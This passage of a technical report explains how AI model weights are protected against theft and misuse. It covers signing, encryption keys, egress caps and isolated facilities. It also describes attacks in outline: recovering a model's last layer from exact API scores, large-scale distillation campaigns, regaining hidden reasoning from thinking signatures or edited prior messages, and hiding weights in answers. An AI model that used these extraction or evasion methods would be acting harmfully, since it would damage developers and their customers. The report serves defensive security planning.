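An outsider can learn about the weights without accessing the file. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 attack in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a model through its API, the interface customers' programs use to send it prompts.

The attack works on the last layer. To choose the next token, a language model multiplies an internal list of d numbers, h, by a matrix W, which gives one score for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary:

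z = W h

Each list of scores, z, might contain 100,000 numbers, but h has only a few thousand. This smaller number, d, is the width of the model, and the lists can vary in only d independent ways. An attacker can find d by collecting the scores for many different prompts and counting how many lists it takes before every further list is a combination of earlier ones. The same lists also determine W, apart from an unknown d × d matrix that mixes its columns.

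Carlini and colleagues did this to two older OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. A thief couldn't run a model with only its last layer. If the trillion-parameter model in the worked example had a width of 16,000 and a vocabulary of 200,000, W would hold 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3% of the total. The provider can also make the attack much harder by not returning exact scores. Even so, the attack shows that encryption may not keep a model's architecture secret.

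### Training a rival on a model's answers

Distillation is a bigger threat because it needs only ordinary answers. A developer sends prompts to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the replies. For each token in a reply, the training software calculates −log p, where p is the probability the student gave that token, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total. The student learns to answer as the teacher would. Because it has its own weights rather than a copy of the teacher's, the teacher's owner has no key that could disable it.

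AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading ones forbid customers to train competing models this way. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The company's September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives much larger numbers:

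| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

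Better detection may explain part of the increase. The totals also include more than one activity, since Zhipu used some of its requests to have Claude tidy up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected.

The most valuable material was Claude's reasoning, the working it writes out before an answer. Anthropic gives customers a summary and a reference to the full text, called a thinking signature, which its service can look up later. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Anthropic's service had legitimate access to the text and retrieved it when asked in the right way, so they didn't need to steal a key. An intruder with a stolen KMS credential gets a DEK in much the same way.

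Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that the campaign began on 1 July and that OpenAI shut it down by 28 July, after finding more than 15,000 users with similar prompts. OpenAI said that nobody had broken its encryption, hacked its systems or opened stored chats. It believes that a core group had links to Moonshot but isn't sure that everyone involved belonged to the same group.

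The surge that OpenAI describes came on 24 and 25 July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, so answers from that surge could only have helped a later model. Business Today raises the possibility that the campaign helped Moonshot build Kimi K3, but that is doubtful for much of the material.

China's government rejects the accusations. The Ministry of Commerce said in a statement about Kimi K3 that the US claims "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. CSET notes that the ministry denied the practice while calling it widespread in both countries. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that independent researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence in July. *Are China’s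 ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that when Anthropic made its first accusations in February, DeepSeek had not yet responded publicly to earlier claims by OpenAI. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that many people accuse the American developers of training on other people's data without permission.

The September reports, which came after the researchers' criticism, are far more specific. The same month, three US agencies said in a joint advisory that such campaigns "form the core" of Chinese AI companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. Outsiders still can't check who was behind the accounts, because the accusers hold the internet addresses, payment details and other records needed to do so. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much of a student model's ability came from them. A developer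 doesn't need to settle these disputes to decide how to protect its own model, since somebody clearly sent the requests.

Researchers have also disagreed about how dangerous a distilled model could be. In 2025, Shah and colleagues thought a teacher's refusals might limit how well a student could acquire its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's later experiments suggest that refusals offer less protection than that. A distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either subject, because it had picked up general reasoning, and the teacher's safeguards did not transfer. Refusals still have some effect. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable, whose safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model.

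### Knowing that a file is the right one

Encryption keeps a model secret, but a server must also check that it has received the right model. GCM's tags are not enough for this, because an intruder on any of the 200 servers that have received DEK-001 could use the key to create valid tags for a sabotaged model. A digital signature lets servers detect the sabotaged model, because they hold only the public key, which an intruder can't use to sign.

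The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for this in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works:

1. The signing program calculates a hash of every file that belongs to the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
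3. It signs the whole manifest with the developer's private key and saves the result as a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. Before using the model, the recipient checks the signature with the public key, calculates the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

One signature over the whole list stops an attacker from combining genuine weights with an altered tokenizer. The format works with company certificates, bare keys or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a login identity so the signer has no long-term key to manage. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, including a 131 GB version of Llama 3.1.

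| | GCM tag | Model signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can create a valid one | Anyone with the DEK | Only someone with the private key |
| Who can check it | Anyone with the DEK | Anyone with the public key |
| What it covers | One encrypted chunk and the details bound to it | Every file in the manifest |
| Use after decryption | None | The recipient can still check the plaintext files |

A developer needs both the authentication tags and the signature. The tags let a server reject a damaged chunk as soon as it arrives, and the signature shows who approved the complete model. The developer can build the public key used to verify the signature into the model loader. The KMS already checks the loader's hash, so if an attacker substitutes another public key, the hash will change and the KMS will refuse to release the DEK.

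CoSAI recommends signing a model at the end of training and again when the developer publishes it, because an insider could tamper with the files in between. Recipients should check the signature right after downloading the model, and ideally again just before loading it into memory. For very large files, CoSAI suggests hashing portions separately so that several processors can share the work.

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is good. CoSAI states that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. If someone poisons the training data without the developer noticing, the developer will sign the poisoned model. An older version with a known fault also keeps its valid signature, so the server still has to look up the expected version in a protected deployment record.

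CoSAI also argues that signing helps developers assert ownership and detect unauthorised distribution. This is the weakest part of its case, because a thief can leave out the signature file, or even use it to convince a buyer that the stolen model is genuine.

### Contracts and laws

Agreements and laws determine who may have a model and what they may do with it, but a key can enforce only some of those rules. The KMS can withhold the key from a server after a licence expires, or release it only to a particular machine or version of the loader. Once the model is running, the KMS cannot detect whether the customer uses it for a forbidden purpose or sells its answers to a competitor as training data.

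Anthropic's experience with distillation shows that a written rule does little by itself. The company doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the distillation campaigns broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. The users got in through resellers with networks of fake accounts. Anthropic could ban the accounts but couldn't recover the answers Claude had already given.

Governments have stronger tools. Just Security published a proposal for the US to respond in stages, on the grounds that AI developers' technical defences have proved insufficient. The measures would be export restrictions on named companies, financial sanctions and official lists of firms linked to China's military. Such penalties may deter a large company that needs foreign customers and chips. They would have much less effect on an anonymous user who posts a model on a message board. China has also threatened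 "countermeasures".

A court may also order a developer, or the custodian that releases its keys, to hand over a copy of the model, and the KMS would log the key release like any other.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest control is to keep fewer copies, because the developer never has to guard, find or delete a copy it didn't make. The old checkpoints are easier to give up than the four regional copies, which keep the service running if a data centre fails, or the copy at the customer's site, which brings in money.

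Giving fewer people access reduces the risk of a leak. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model in a given year, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one leak among n people that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 9.5% for 100 people and 1% for 10.

If every export of the weights needs two people's approval, a leak requires at least two dishonest people. Suppose each of 100 people with access has a 0.1% chance of being dishonest. The chance that two or more of them are dishonest is about 0.5%, and they would still have to find and trust each other. Removing 90 people's access instead would leave about a 1% chance that at least one of the remaining ten is dishonest, so two-person approval reduces the risk more in this example. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and real leaks aren't independent, since a foreign government might recruit several employees.

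Requiring approval delays urgent work, and people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them. It also controls only the actions that go through the approval system, so an engineer with administrator rights on a server that holds plaintext weights can access them without submitting a request.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weights are large, so a developer can make theft slow by capping the data that leaves a building. The time is the file's size in bits divided by the rate. For the 2 TB model at 100 megabits per second, that is:

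(2 × 10¹² × 8) / 10⁸ = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

| What leaves | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint | 14 TB | 13 days | 3.5 years |
| Full model | 2 TB | 44 hours | 185 days |
| 4-bit model | 0.5 TB | 11 hours | 46 days |
| Small adapter | 1 GB | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| DEK | 32 bytes | 0.003 milliseconds | 0.3 milliseconds |

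A thief would probably quantise the model first, so the developer should plan using the 4-bit row. At the lower rate, investigators would have weeks to notice the theft.

The cap must be high enough to carry the service's own traffic. If each of the 200 servers produces 5,000 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes per token, the answers take up 32 megabits per second. A cap of 1 megabit per second would let through only about 3% of them. A cap of 100 megabits per second would leave 68 spare, and a thief could use that to copy out the full model in under three days. With a cap of 35 megabits per second, a thief using only the spare capacity would need about two months, but customers would have to wait whenever demand rose by more than about 9%.

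The cap on outbound data should be enforced on separate hardware, as in the SL5 draft, because an intruder who controls the servers could change a cap set in their software. The cap also slows the developer's own transfers. Sending a new version of the model to another region would take as long as stealing it, so staff may have to carry encrypted drives between sites.

The last row of the table is the most important for key management. A thief can transfer a DEK out almost instantly at any speed, then use it to decrypt any copy of the file stored elsewhere. If the developer keeps the encrypted model in ordinary cloud storage, the cap around the inference servers provides very little protection. To benefit from the cap, the developer has to keep the encrypted files behind it too.

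A cap doesn't stop distillation either. If each of Alibaba's reported 151 million exchanges returned 2,000 tokens, the answers would total about 1.2 TB over three months, an average of 1.2 megabits per second, and would look like ordinary customer traffic.

### Isolated facilities

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers designed from the start to protect trained models at Security Level 5, which means protection against the most capable governments. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. It limits each component to the functions it needs and uses formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about a design, for the most critical components.

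Inference needs traffic both ways, since prompts go in and answers come out. If each has its own one-way path, an outside attacker can't send commands in through the answer path. But a compromised server could still try to hide pieces of the weights in its answers, so a limit on the answer path would be worthwhile.

RAND says that developers could build such facilities now with proven technology, and it recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. It accepts that the facilities wouldn't suit most services, because they have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A model in one of them couldn't freely browse the web or call customers' systems, which much of today's agent work requires. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The proposal covers models that are already trained, so the developer would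 still have to protect the model during the months of training.

### Monitoring queries

Distillation uses ordinary requests to the model, so the provider has to find it among legitimate ones. Limits on each account don't help much. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba made nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account, which a busy customer's coding agent could also produce. OpenAI's surge was spread even thinner, at up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, or about four each.

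Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, matching timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. It tries to trace related accounts to one organisation so it can block them together. It also summarises Claude's reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training. With Claude Fable 5.1, it began preventing new API accounts from editing the messages that come before that reasoning, a common trick for getting Claude to reveal it. Accounts that show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country may have to verify their identity.

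These measures affect honest customers too. They can't check the model's full reasoning, and some have to hand over identity documents. Shah and colleagues warn that detection systems can flag harmless requests, slow down answers and be expensive to run. Close monitoring also conflicts with confidential inference, which is meant to hide the customer's prompts from everyone, including the provider.

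The sale of conversations is the hardest route to block. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Anthropic says that SenseTime trained on purchased logs, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect them. Ordinary users wrote those prompts, so their requests would show no sign of distillation.

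| Gap | Control | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and research need plaintext weights | Interfaces that don't return the weights; TEEs where practical | People who run the interfaces; slower research |
| Inference servers hold plaintext weights | Attested TEEs in guarded buildings | Physical attacks on TEEs; flaws in approved software |
| Backups and caches contain plaintext | Encrypted backups; regular scans; purging of affected drives | Copies on machines that the developer can't search |
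| Authorised people leak the model | Fewer copies; two-person approval; a watermark for each customer | Collusion; customers with physical access |
| An intruder sends the weights out | A hardware cap on outgoing data; isolated facilities | Slow theft; adapters and keys, which are small enough to leave quickly |
| Exact scores reveal part of the model | Returning less precise scores, or none | Whatever an attacker can infer from ordinary answers |
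| Competitors train on the answers | Monitoring across accounts; identity checks; summarised reasoning | Purchased conversations; campaigns spread over thousands of accounts |
| A server loads the wrong model | A signature check before loading; a protected record of the expected version | Faults from before signing; a stolen signing key |
| Someone breaks a licence or law | Expiring access to keys; lawsuits and sanctions | Misuse that the KMS can't detect; people whom no court can reach |
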